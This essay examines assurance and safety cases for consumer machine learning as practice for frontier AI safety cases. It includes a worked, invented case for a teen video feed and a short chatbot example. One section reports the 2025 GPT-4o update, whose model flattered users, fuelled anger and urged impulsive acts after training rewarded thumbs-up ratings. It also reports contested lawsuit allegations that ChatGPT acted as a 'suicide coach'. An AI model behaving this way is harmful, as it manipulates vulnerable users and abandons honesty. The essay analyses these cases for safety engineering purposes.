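# Assurance cases for consumer machine learning as practice for frontier AI safety cases

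## Assurance cases and the argument for practising on everyday products

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property, such as security or reliability, in a stated context of use. A safety case is an assurance case that argues the system is acceptably safe. Nuclear operators, railways and oil companies have written safety cases for decades. Since 2024, developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems, have begun to adopt the method for catastrophic harms, but they have very little experience with it. They might gain some by writing assurance cases for the machine learning in everyday products, such as recommenders, ranking systems and ordinary chatbots, if mistakes there do little harm and the lessons also apply to frontier AI.

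### What a safety case contains

The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assurance case as a "reasoned and compelling argument", supported by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a specified use and setting. The standard comes from the Assurance Case Working Group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network. Writers on AI often borrow the very similar definition of a safety case in the UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56.

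A kettle is enough to show the parts. Here is a complete, if poor, safety case for an invented one:

- This kettle is acceptably safe for boiling water in a home kitchen.
- It could seriously hurt someone in two ways, by electric shock or by catching fire after it boils dry, and the design prevents both.
- Tests on 50 kettles found no current leaking to the body, and in 500 trials the cut-out switched a dry kettle off every time.

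The first line is the top claim, which everything else in the case has to support. "In a home kitchen" is its context, so the case does not cover a kettle on a building site. The second line contains two sub-claims, that the kettle will not shock anyone and that it will not catch fire. It also contains the reasoning that connects them to the top claim, which is that these are the only serious hazards (states of the system that can lead to harm in its setting), so a design that prevents both is safe. The third line is the evidence.

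Once the reasoning is on paper, its weakness is easy to see. A reviewer who points out that a child could pull the cord and be scalded has found a defeater, a specific reason to doubt some part of a case, and no amount of insulation testing will answer it. The evidence also has a gap, because five hundred trials without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a cut-out that fails about once in every 170 dry boils. The case still has to explain why that residual risk, the risk left after all the safety measures, is acceptable.

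Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, identified this explicit argument as the new part of the method. Rushby wrote that conventional standards essentially specify only the evidence a manufacturer must produce. Such a standard could require both kettle tests without requiring the manufacturer to explain what they prove about children.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. They require the claim to concern an outcome, such as "the system is safe enough". "The team tested the system with the best available techniques" does not qualify, because a team can do that and still ship something dangerous. They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the reader assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Typically the developer writes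 the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or regulator then uses it to decide whether to go ahead.

Assurance cases can grow long, so authors often draw them as diagrams. Goal Structuring Notation, or GSN, is a diagram format that shows claims (called goals), the reasoning between them (strategies), their context, and pointers to the evidence below them (solutions). The kettle's diagram would have one goal at the top, a strategy beneath it ("argue over each hazard"), then two smaller goals, each supported by its own solution. The 2021 version of the standard introduced notation for counter-arguments, so an author can attach the one about a child being scalded to the exact part of the diagram it challenges. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes conditional arguments for systems built out of other systems, in which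 system A is safe given that system B is in a certain configuration. A chatbot assembled from a model, a filter and an app would need several of these arguments.

### From reactors to language models

Safety cases came out of British nuclear regulation. According to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the industry adopted them in 1965 in response to the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor. The change was part of a move from compliance-based to goal-based regulation. Under compliance, an operator satisfies the regulator by following set rules. Under the goal-based approach, the regulator sets the goal, and the operator chooses the means and argues that they are sufficient. The reasoning was that operators know their own plant best, and that fixed rules fall behind in an industry that changes quickly.

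Other British industries followed, usually after a disaster of their own. Offshore oil and gas adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988, and the railways did so after the King's Cross escalator fire of 1987 and the Clapham derailment of 1988. High-rise housing followed most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists defence, aviation, cars and medicine among the other fields that now use them.

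Frontier AI developers took an interest in safety cases before their industry had suffered a disaster like Piper Alpha. In 2024 the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a research programme on safety cases and noted that two developers had already written the idea into their policies. Anthropic had included "affirmative cases" in a sketch of the rules for its ASL-4 safety level, and Google DeepMind had listed a "safety case with red team validation" as one of its levels of mitigation. A red team is a group whose job is to break the safety measures. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes what followed. AISI researchers published sketches and templates of safety cases, including an inability argument for cyberattacks, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing in question. The concept also appeared in two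 international documents on AI safety, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus.

AISI acknowledged in 2024 that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. It still wanted to start "significantly ahead of when we can write full safety cases", by sketching the arguments and seeing where they failed. People who argue for practising on everyday products also want to start early, but with easier material.

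### Three meanings of low stakes

Ordinary consumer ML is machine learning in everyday products, where a single error usually does little harm and someone can correct it. A music app that picks the next song is a clear example, and so is a shop's search ranking. People call such products low-stakes, and the phrase covers three separate conditions:

- Each use does little harm. The listener hears a dull song and skips it.
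- The harm is reversible. The shopper returns the shoes.
- The total harm, summed over everyone who uses the product, is small.

Claims about reversibility need some care, because a company can often roll back its product faster than anyone can undo the harm it caused. Restoring last week's model may take a day, but that doesn't help a user who has already quit a job on the advice of the model it replaces.

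The third condition can fail while the first holds, and scale is the reason. Suppose that a product does serious harm in one session out of 10 million and none in the rest. Averaged over sessions, the harm per use is close to nothing. At 100 million sessions a day, the expected number of harms is

100,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 10 per day,

or about 3,650 a year. To get down to one a year, the firm would need a rate below one in 36.5 billion sessions. Small harms add up in the same way. A feed that costs its user one minute of sleep per session has done nobody a noticeable injury, yet at the same volume it uses up about 190 years of sleep every day.

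In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It called conversations that raise such concerns "extremely rare". *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis*, from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, puts the number of weekly users at roughly 800 million, so that share is more than a million people a week.

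That number covers people in distress who talked to ChatGPT. OpenAI did not say how many people ChatGPT harmed. The company estimated that replies that missed its own standard in conversations about self-harm fell by 65 percent, but it did not give the rate before or after. If a bad reply left even one in 10,000 of those 1.2 million people worse off, that would be 120 people a week.

### The objection that consumer products are not low-stakes

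Some critics would reject the label. In February 2026, Costello, Kavanaugh and colleagues, who are public-health and law scholars, published *Understanding Algorithms and Platform Design*, a primer for judges on feeds that rank posts by predicted engagement. Such a feed tracks users' behavior, including their pauses and scroll speed, predicts what will hold their attention, shows it to them, and adjusts to their reactions. The scholars argue that this loop predictably harms minors by exposing them to violent or sexual material they never looked for, moving them from general-interest posts to more extreme ones, and making them use the app compulsively, which worsens their sleep and mood.

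The primer's backer, an endowment of the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, has an interest in the subject. The research the primer summarises links design features to longer use and more extreme material, but does not establish that the features cause either. Its account of the mechanism is still a problem for anyone who calls a product low-stakes because a single error does little harm. The primer attributes the harm to curation at scale rather than to any single post, so a reviewer could examine a thousand recommendations one at a time, find each acceptable, and miss the harm. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem with chatbots, where a request can look ordinary alone but alarming beside what the same person wrote earlier, sometimes in a different conversation.

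The best-documented chatbot case comes from the developer itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version became sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, which users sometimes give to a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

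OpenAI's automated tests of the new version looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the launch process had no test for sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch based on the favourable results. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began a full return to the old version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

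So the product was reversible within days, and most of the conversations presumably did no lasting damage. The total harm can't be determined from these facts, and OpenAI gave no count of people hurt. It named mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour as concerns, and concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch.

Lawsuits allege much more serious harm. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported the complaint of Matthew and Maria Raine, who accuse OpenAI of design choices that put engagement ahead of safety and say that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" to their son Adam, who died by suicide. OpenAI denies that its product caused the death and told the court that the chatbot had directed the 16-year-old to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling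 Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on a single day in October 2026, mainly alleging that OpenAI claimed without basis that harmful products were safe. These remain allegations, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting in December 2026 to learn whether the law can hold the company responsible.

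The objection that everyday products are not low-stakes holds for a general-purpose chatbot, and probably for a feed that ranks posts for teenagers. It is much weaker for a recipe search or a playlist for adults. The claim that a product is low-stakes therefore needs evidence for each product, like any other claim in a safety case. If the claim fails, there is more reason to write a safety case because there is more to protect, but writing it is no longer low-stakes practice.

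### The practice argument

The practice argument holds that writing assurance cases for ordinary consumer ML prepares people and institutions to write and judge safety cases for frontier AI. No single source makes it from start to finish. What follows is a reconstruction from scattered sources, most of them about safety-critical engineering or frontier AI, with consumer products hardly in view. It needs six premises:

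1. A firm can state the safety of an everyday ML product as a claim that evidence could show to be false.
2. Searching a case for defeaters finds real flaws.
3. Firms will write such cases, and reviewers can tell the good ones from the bad.
4. Use of the product shows whether the case was right.
5. Writing a case makes the team more careful.
6. The skills carry over to frontier safety cases.

Nothing in the method limits it to reactors and aircraft. The working group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) treats an assurance case as usable for any property of a system. But "safe" may not be a definite enough property to test for a recommender or a chatbot. The illustrative objective in Buhl and colleagues is a chance below one in 10 million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Such an event is clearly defined, but a rate that low is nearly impossible to measure. Consumer products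 tend to produce plenty of events, but people disagree about which of them are bad. When OpenAI had clinicians rate the same replies to users in distress, the clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 percent of the time. Any claim about the share of bad replies is therefore subject to the same disagreement.

Buhl and colleagues expect an explicit, structured argument to help developers and outsiders spot shortcomings in a frontier system's risk assessment, though they don't present this as a measured result. OpenAI's decision to launch the GPT-4o update had the kind of gap such an argument is supposed to expose. The company inferred that the model behaved well because the tests looked good and users liked it, but nobody had tested for the behaviour that went wrong. A written case might have made that inference visible. It might also have changed nothing, since the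 company already knew of its testers' doubts and launched anyway.

Buhl and colleagues advise frontier developers to start producing safety cases now, build up the staff and procedures for reviewing them, and share what they learn. They list the shortage of capable reviewers as an unsolved problem. Makers of consumer products have received no comparable advice from them, and have some reasons to hesitate. One is the work of keeping a case up to date. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group wants a case to stay current with its system from first concept to retirement, and GPT-4o alone went through five major updates in ChatGPT in about a year. Another reason is that a plaintiff could quote a candid list of hazards, just as the state complaints that Bernard and Hendrix describe quote OpenAI's own admissions about an incident involving its AI agents. A sound case could also help a firm defend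 itself, so the risk of lawsuits may either discourage firms from writing one or encourage them to.

Everyday products look most attractive as practice because of the feedback they give. A frontier safety case about a catastrophe may never be tested by events, whereas OpenAI learned within two days that it had misjudged the GPT-4o update. It learned this quickly because large numbers of users could see the behaviour for themselves. Rare and severe harms come to light slowly, and then people dispute the cause, as OpenAI and the Raines do. A firm also needs a great many sessions to learn whether a rare harm occurs, and over that many sessions even a rare harm adds up.

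Some people have long argued that writing a safety case makes people more careful. Habli and colleagues say that arguably the method's greatest strength is its mindset of continually and openly considering what could go wrong. They also acknowledge that without this mindset the work can decay into what critics call paper safety, documents that satisfy a procedure but leave the system as dangerous as before. A review found this problem after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. According to Buhl and colleagues, practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, though there is little empirical evidence either way. Habli and colleagues think industries have adopted them because they look as though they should work.

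AISI has made the most direct comment of any frontier AI body on the last premise, that the skills carry over. It wrote that experience with safety cases for less capable models is "helpful but insufficient, as many ...". AISI was referring to AI models in general, and a playlist recommender is much further from the frontier than last year's chatbot. Feakins and colleagues examine a parallel inference, from the record of safety cases in nuclear power and aviation to their use for frontier AI. They point out that it holds only if people actually adopt the techniques and not just the name. Practice on consumer ML would have to meet the same condition.

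One obstacle to using consumer products as practice is that their safety cases cover a different subject. Habli and colleagues describe frontier safety cases as mostly about whether a model has dangerous capabilities, in isolation from any particular setting. A case for a consumer product is about how a known system affects the people who use it. Habli and colleagues want to join the two, with the general-purpose model as one part of a larger argument about the system, its users and its surroundings. If frontier developers adopt this approach, a team that has argued about hazards and users for an ordinary chatbot will already have done part of the work, but if they keep to capabilities, the team will have practised a different kind of argument.

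## What a safety argument for a recommender or chatbot has to say

The practice argument's first premise is that a firm can make a falsifiable claim about a product's safety. The simplest way to test that premise is to write such a claim and try to support it. Everything in the main example here is invented, including the numbers. There are few real cases, and they are discussed later.

A company runs an app that plays short videos one after another. It is about to replace the model that ranks them, and wants to argue that the new model is safe for teenagers. Its top claim is:

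*For users aged 13 to 17, fewer than 1 session in 100,000 contains five or more self-harm videos in a row.*

A session is a stretch of use with no break longer than 30 minutes. A self-harm video is one that shows, describes or discusses self-harm. The app bans videos that encourage self-harm but allows recovery stories, sad songs and news reports, so a run of five self-harm videos may break no rules.

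### Finding the hazard

To reach that claim, the company needs a hazard analysis, an organised search for the ways a system could hurt someone. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) applies two of safety engineers' methods to machine learning. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list how each part of a system could fail. In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they model the system as feedback loops, in which a controller acts on something and gets information back, and look for unsafe states, including those that arise without any failure.

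Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would identify a classifier that misses a harmful video, but the app's worst problem can occur when every part works as its designers intended. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the ranking model is a controller, its action is the choice of the next video, and its feedback is how long the user watches. If a 15-year-old in distress lingers on videos about self-harm, this loop can soon fill the feed with them.

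The company's staff control the model in another loop, and their feedback comes from metrics. The Integrity Institute, a network of people who have worked on platform safety, says metrics are often central to the decision to release a ranking change. If the staff see average watch time but not runs of self-harm videos, this feed will look to them like an improvement.

The work need not be enormous. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of a service. If they had done this at the outset, they would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Reliability is easier to analyze than teenagers' mental health, though, because engineers can usually tell when a service is down.

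*E-LENS* (2025), which uses STPA for AI ethics, separates a hazard from the loss it may lead to. In the example, the loss is that a teenager comes to harm and the hazard is a feed full of self-harm videos. The company can count such feeds, but it mostly can't see the harm.

Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, propose that auditors turn a hazard into something testable by writing a scenario that names the affected party, that party's relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's part in it and any wider impact. In one of their examples, a user in their early twenties is in a personal crisis, and TikTok's main feed exposes them excessively to self-harm videos. The invented claim is similar, but it replaces "excessively" with "five in a row" and leaves out the personal crisis, because the app has no reliable way to know who is in one. Both changes make the claim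 easier to test but take it further from what people worry about.

Meßmer and Degeling also warn that the spread of harmful content on a platform does not by itself prove an effect on anyone's mental health. The top claim covers only what the feed shows, so the company needs a separate argument, from psychological research, that runs of five are dangerous and that shorter ones are tolerable.

### The case and the evidence under it

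The case covers the new model in the app's main feed for users aged 13 to 17, but not search or private messages. Its author has to explain how the app determines a user's age. If the app relies on the birth date users enter, a 14-year-old who enters 1990 as their birth year falls outside the case but still sees the feed. The British regulator's code for children's safety addresses this by having services treat every user as a child unless a highly effective age check has shown otherwise.

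Under the top claim are five sub-claims:

| Part of the system | Sub-claim | Evidence (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The data reflect how teenagers now use the app | Comparison with last month's teenage sessions |
| Ranking objective | After one self-harm video, the next is another at most 30 percent of the time | Test accounts that linger on such videos |
| Content classifier | It flags at least 90 percent of self-harm videos | 20,000 test videos that its developers never saw |
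| Limit on repetition | The feed shows a teenager at most one flagged video in any ten | Inspection of the code and a replay of a million recorded sessions |
| Monitoring | Staff learn of a breach within a day and can restore the old model within an hour | A drill |

For the parts that involve machine learning, the company can borrow a method from the University of York called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages ends with a template in Goal Structuring Notation for the engineers to fill in. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) focuses mainly on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. The content classifier fits that description well.

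Stage 1, scoping, defines what the component must do for the whole system to be safe. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) use the example of a self-driving car that must notice stop signs. They derive a requirement from the car's speed, brakes and camera that the detector must find and correctly locate a sign in 95 percent of the frames in which one is within 80 metres. The app's engineers would derive the classifier's requirement from the limit on repetition, which can count only the videos that the classifier flags.

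In stage 2 the engineers turn this requirement into numbers for training and testing. For the stop signs, that means scoring at least 0.90 on a standard measure of object detection, including in rain, fog and glare. For the app, it means flagging 90 percent of self-harm videos, whether the reference to self-harm is in the picture, the speech, the caption or a new code word used by teenagers. Someone then has to justify the 90 percent figure. Paterson and colleagues list how to define precise safety metrics as one of the open questions for their method.

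Stage 3 concerns the data, which should be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. The stop-sign images came from Germany, so the engineers had to remove signs that don't exist on British roads. The app's team would have similar problems with videos from other countries or from adult users, but would probably have more trouble with accuracy, because videos about self-harm are harder to label than stop signs. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) reports that recommenders often struggle with context and may associate videos that promote eating disorders with videos about recovering from them. A hurried labeller could similarly confuse videos that promote self-harm with videos about recovering from it, and the classifier would learn that mistake.

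The developers build the model in stage 4 and log their decisions, including what they trained it to maximise. In stage 5 a separate team verifies it on fresh data that deliberately over-represents difficult but realistic cases. Stage 6 covers deployment and combines two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the running model against its requirements, for example with a nightly count of runs. Offline monitoring looks for changes in the world that make the requirements wrong. When a team applied AMLAS to a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, clinical use revealed hazards the designers hadn't listed, and the team reopened the hazard analysis.

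### How the sub-claims add up

Good results on single videos are not enough to support the top claim. Suppose 1 in 10,000 videos the app shows is about self-harm and a session contains 100 videos. If the app picked each video independently, five self-harm videos in a row would turn up about once in a billion billion sessions.

A recommender doesn't pick independently. Say that 1 session in 100 contains a self-harm video and that each one is followed by another 30 percent of the time, the most that the sub-claim about the ranking objective allows. A run of five then needs four such continuations:

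1/100 × 0.3⁴ = 0.000081

That is about 8 sessions in 100,000, eight times the limit. Lowering the 30 percent to 10 percent would cut the rate to 1 in a million, so the rate depends mostly on how likely the model is to follow one video with another like it.

The limit on repetition also helps. It lets through at most one flagged video in ten, so a run of five can happen only if the classifier misses at least four of them. If it misses one video in ten and its misses are independent, the chance of that is

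5 × 0.9 × 0.1⁴ + 0.1⁵ = 0.00046

or about 1 in 2,200. The overall rate falls to about 1 session in 27 million, and the company appears to have a huge margin.

Most of that margin depends on the assumption of independence. When a new code word spreads, the classifier may miss every video that uses it, while the ranking model will still group those videos together because the same people watch them. If these videos account for a quarter of the runs, the limit never triggers for those runs, and the rate is about 2 in 100,000, twice what the top claim allows. A reviewer would also look for other ways to attack the case.

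Safety standards for machinery grade safety functions by how rarely they may fail. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) compares those targets with the error rates of machine learning models. The strictest grade allows one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands. On common classification tasks, models generally get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 wrong, even after much effort to reduce errors. No single classifier could meet the strictest target, so a system meant to reach 1 in 100,000 has to combine several, and its safety case has to show that they don't fail together.

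### Harm that builds up over a sequence

Some platforms already treat repetition as a hazard. YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens* describes safeguards, introduced in 2023, that limit recommendations of videos that may be fine alone but could become a problem for some young viewers when repeated. The safeguards now cover six categories, including videos that idealise certain body weights and videos that show intimidation without physical contact. The document gives no figure for how much repetition is too much.

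The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and learns from a reward. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt AMLAS to such models. They argue that it is hard to define a safe action in isolation, so engineers should examine whole sequences of actions. A ranking model is similar even when its makers train it another way, because each video it shows affects what the user does next, and so what it shows after that.

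Their example is a delivery vehicle that may cross unsafe zones but must not spend too long in them. The hazard analysis found that a total of about 20 timesteps in such zones could put the cargo at substantial risk. The resulting requirement is that the vehicle "will not be in an unsafe zone for longer than 20 timesteps". An engineer could read that as a limit on each visit and build a vehicle that makes ten visits of 19 timesteps each.

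The video app's top claim has this weakness. A feed that alternates self-harm and football for two hours never shows five self-harm videos in a row, or even two. The company could instead limit the total, to eight self-harm videos in a session for example, but then the count resets when a user closes the app for 31 minutes. It could also count over a week. Each limit catches something the previous one missed, and each needs its own evidence about how much is harmful. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, notes that a safety requirement can limit how errors are distributed, for instance by capping successive errors, as well as their average rate, but whoever writes the case still has to decide which pattern matters.

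### When the objective is the hazard

The invented company trains its ranking model to maximise watch time, as many real platforms do at least in part. The case treats this as a background fact and adds safeguards, which is reasonable if the only hazard is a certain kind of video. Meßmer and Degeling describe how a feed could also harm a user in crisis regardless of its content, because prolonged use keeps that person from friends and family who might help.

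Reinforcement learning has a standard way to combine a goal with a safety limit, called a constrained Markov decision process. The model maximises its expected reward on condition that the expected total of some cost stays below a threshold. For the app, the reward could be watch time and the cost could be runs of self-harm videos:

maximise expected watch time, subject to expected runs per session < 1/100,000

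This works because the reward and the cost are different quantities. If long sessions are themselves the harm, the two are the same, and the constraint caps what the company wants to increase. No classifier or repetition limit will help. The company has to write another claim, perhaps that fewer than 1 in 1,000 teenage sessions on a school night continue past midnight. To meet it, the company may have to change what the model optimises.

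People vs Big Tech, a coalition critical of large platforms, wants them to change their objectives directly, away from engagement, especially short-term engagement, and towards relevance and credibility. There is some evidence that the details of an objective matter. After Facebook introduced emoji reactions in 2016, it weighted them five times as heavily as a "like". Meßmer and Degeling report that critics blamed the weighting for spreading misinformation and violent content, and that users received less problematic content when Facebook eventually backtracked. They don't describe a controlled comparison, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

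AMLAS would not catch a bad objective on its own. It allows factors other than safety to influence the design as long as the safety requirements still hold, and it assumes that those requirements are right. If nobody lists prolonged use as a hazard, the company can complete all six stages correctly and produce a sound argument that leaves that hazard out.

### A model that changes every night

So far the example has had one new model, but in practice the company retrains its ranking model every night on the day's viewing. If the separate team takes two weeks to verify a model, the app will have replaced that model 13 or 14 nights before the team reports on it.

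AMLAS provides for updates by applying its deployment stage to every version of a system. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that machine-learning systems change more often than the systems safety engineers are used to, but they leave open how to keep requirements and test evidence valid throughout a system's life, and name continuous assurance as future work. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) combines reusable templates for AI safety cases with dynamic assurance, which broadly means updating a case as the system changes.

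The app's safety case can instead argue about the process that produces the models. It would claim that any model the pipeline releases has passed a fixed set of automatic tests, and that if a candidate fails, the app keeps the previous night's model. People would then review the case only when the pipeline changes, such as when it gets a new objective, new kinds of data or new tests. Regular checks on the live feed would continue whether or not the pipeline changes. Ofcom's *Evaluating recommender systems*, research for the British communications regulator, recommends regular evaluation over one-off exercises. It discusses A/B tests (which compare two versions on live users), debugging exercises and user surveys.

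The argument now depends entirely on the tests, which is its weak point. If ten bad candidates a year come out of training and the tests catch 95 percent of them, one gets through every two years on average. The tests also can't check the top claim directly overnight, because it takes a very large number of sessions to observe an event this rare. They have to use a stand-in, such as how often the feed follows one self-harm video with another for a set of test accounts. The company needs evidence that the stand-in still tracks the real rate. It can stop doing so without any change to the pipeline, because teenagers change what they watch and how they talk about it.

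### A shorter case for a chatbot

A general chatbot can have a case of the same form. Here is an invented one for adults:

- Fewer than 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a reply that could contribute to serious harm.
- The serious hazards are encouragement of self-harm, dangerous medical advice, help with violence, support for a delusion, and anything else.
- For each named hazard, tests and samples of real conversations show a rate well below the limit.
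- For "anything else", reviewers read a random sample of conversations and found nothing serious.

A video app chooses from a catalogue of existing videos, so the company could in principle label all of them. The user can do little except watch, skip or tap. A chatbot composes a new reply to whatever the user types, so nobody can list the possible conversations in advance.

According to *From Silos to Systems* (2024), hazard analysis is harder for AI because the system is opaque, its capabilities are uncertain, its outputs are complex and its possible harms are diverse. Adler and Klaes make a related point about mobile robots, which may follow their specification exactly and still do something unsafe if the engineers never thought of some kind of moving object. Chatbot developers face the same problem with topics of conversation, since users might bring up anything.

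Researchers have nevertheless built lists of chatbot risks that cover most of the issues they find. *Safety Nudges* (2026) presents one for general-purpose chatbots. Three people applied it to 100 real conversations to check its coverage. In the paper's field study, only 1.4 percent of the issues a language model identified fell into the category "other".

That rate is encouraging for a taxonomy but may be too high for a safety case. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100 contains some issue and that 1.4 percent of those issues are unlisted. Unlisted issues would then appear in 14 conversations in 100,000. Even if only a tenth of them were serious, they would exceed the chatbot's whole limit without counting the named hazards. The 1.4 percent also covers only issues that the language model flagged, and there is a good chance that the model will miss a hazard nobody has thought of. The list deliberately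 excludes effects that one conversation generally can't reveal, such as lost jobs and environmental harm. A growing dependence on the chatbot can also be hard to see in one conversation.

AMLAS is less help here too, since Paterson and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with traditional components, not large language models. A company can shorten the list of hazards by narrowing the context. A bot that discusses only train times has a manageable list, but it is no longer a general chatbot, and the company must also argue that it declines everything else. Feakins and colleagues find the same uncertainty at the frontier, where it is unclear which hazardous events a developer should identify.

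So the first premise holds for the video app, as long as the claim is about runs of a certain kind of video rather than safety as a whole. For the chatbot, it holds for each hazard separately. To conclude that the chatbot is safe because each listed hazard is rare, a company must judge that the list is long enough. It can't prove that the list is complete, though it may discover hazards that it missed.

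### Who sets the threshold

The invented case gives no reason for its limit of 1 session in 100,000, and AMLAS does not supply such numbers. Hawkins and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as an input from domain experts or regulations. They suggest deriving it from an existing system, existing standards or the views of stakeholders, including users.

British regulation gives the app a rule but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate. Ofcom's *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* recommends that riskier services design their recommenders to keep content out of children's feeds whenever available information indicates that it may belong to the most serious category, which includes material on suicide and self-harm. A company that follows the recommended measures counts as complying with the duties they cover. It may instead choose its own measures,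 but must then record how it thinks they satisfy the law. Such a record is similar to a safety case but less demanding.

A company could follow this rule and still fail the invented top claim if it excluded every video that its systems flagged but showed long runs of videos that they missed. Another could meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 but fall short of the code by knowingly leaving single flagged videos in the feed. The Molly Rose Foundation (2025), a charity founded after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, calls Ofcom's code "wholly insufficient" and says that it leaves children inadequately protected from algorithmic harm. People who hold that view would probably not accept a permitted rate set by the company itself.

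There is no official number, so the company decides. YouTube at least chose its six categories with a committee of independent experts in child development and media. In 2023, before the first risk assessments under a new European Union law were due, Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech complained in *Fixing recommender systems* that each large platform could choose its own metrics and methods.

The limit's unit matters as much as its number. If teenagers open the app 20 million times a day, the limit allows up to 200 bad sessions a day, or 73,000 a year. That could mean one each for 73,000 teenagers, or 73 each for 1,000. The top claim would be true either way. A personalised feed is likely to concentrate bad sessions among fewer users because it responds to those who linger, so a careful reviewer would also want a limit per user.

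### Why two auditors may disagree

A risk acceptance criterion is a rule for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough. Companies mostly use one of three:

- **No worse than before.** The new system must be at least as safe as the one it replaces.
- **Below a fixed rate.** The risk must stay under a number that someone set in advance.
- **As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).** The company must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth.

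Suppose the old ranking model produced 0.5 bad sessions in 100,000 and the new one produces 0.8. An auditor who applies the fixed rate of 1 in 100,000 approves the new model, but an auditor who compares it with the old one rejects it. If the old rate had been 3 and the new one 2, their decisions would be reversed. The company could reduce the 0.8 to 0.2 by tightening its limit on repetition, but it would lose 0.3 percent of teenage watch time. Under ALARP it has to tighten the limit before the new model is approved, unless it can show that the loss is out of all proportion to the benefit.

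Each criterion has a weakness. A comparison with the old model is only as good as the old model, and nightly retraining can make it worthless. Suppose the automatic tests allow risk to rise by 1 percent each night, to account for noise, and always compare the new model with the previous night's. In the worst case, the risk could multiply by 1.01³⁶⁵, or about 38, in a year without a failed test. The company therefore has to compare every new model with the same baseline. A fixed rate gives the company no reason to improve once it has met that rate. ALARP does give it a reason, but a company that has done everything practicable may still have a dangerous product, so engineers usually pair ALARP with an upper limit.

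Auditors who agree on the criterion can still disagree about the evidence. In Burton's account, a system is acceptable if the measured share of inputs on which it behaves safely exceeds the criterion, which for the app would be 99.999 percent of sessions. This measurement is always an approximation, because nobody fully knows how often each kind of input will occur in use. For example, a test in a quiet month will miss a week when a celebrity's death fills the app with videos about suicide.

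Some auditors would object to using a number at all. The standard for road vehicles that Burton discusses requires quantitative criteria, but Meßmer and Degeling think it is impossible to determine the probability of such harms objectively. They consider a numerical score for the damage to someone's self-esteem "too subjective and even borderline cynical". They would sort scenarios into high and normal priority, according to how many people are affected, whether the harm is reversible and what the platform already does about it. Auditors trained in these two approaches might therefore disagree about the app's case even before looking at the data.

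The cost side of ALARP is no easier to settle. The company counts the 0.3 percent loss of watch time as the cost of the tighter limit. An auditor who thinks teenagers already spend too long on the app would count it as a second benefit and see no reason left to refuse the limit.

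## Assurance cases published for everyday machine learning

A search in December 2026 found no full assurance case that a company had published for a deployed recommender or consumer chatbot, though companies may keep some private. The closest example it found was in Aftab's thesis on clinical conversational agents, which builds a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation for an agent that NHS hospitals have deployed. The NHS already requires safety cases for some of its software.

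The arguments that researchers have published for everyday products mostly have little real evidence to support them. Testing firms have gathered real evidence but haven't used it to make such arguments.
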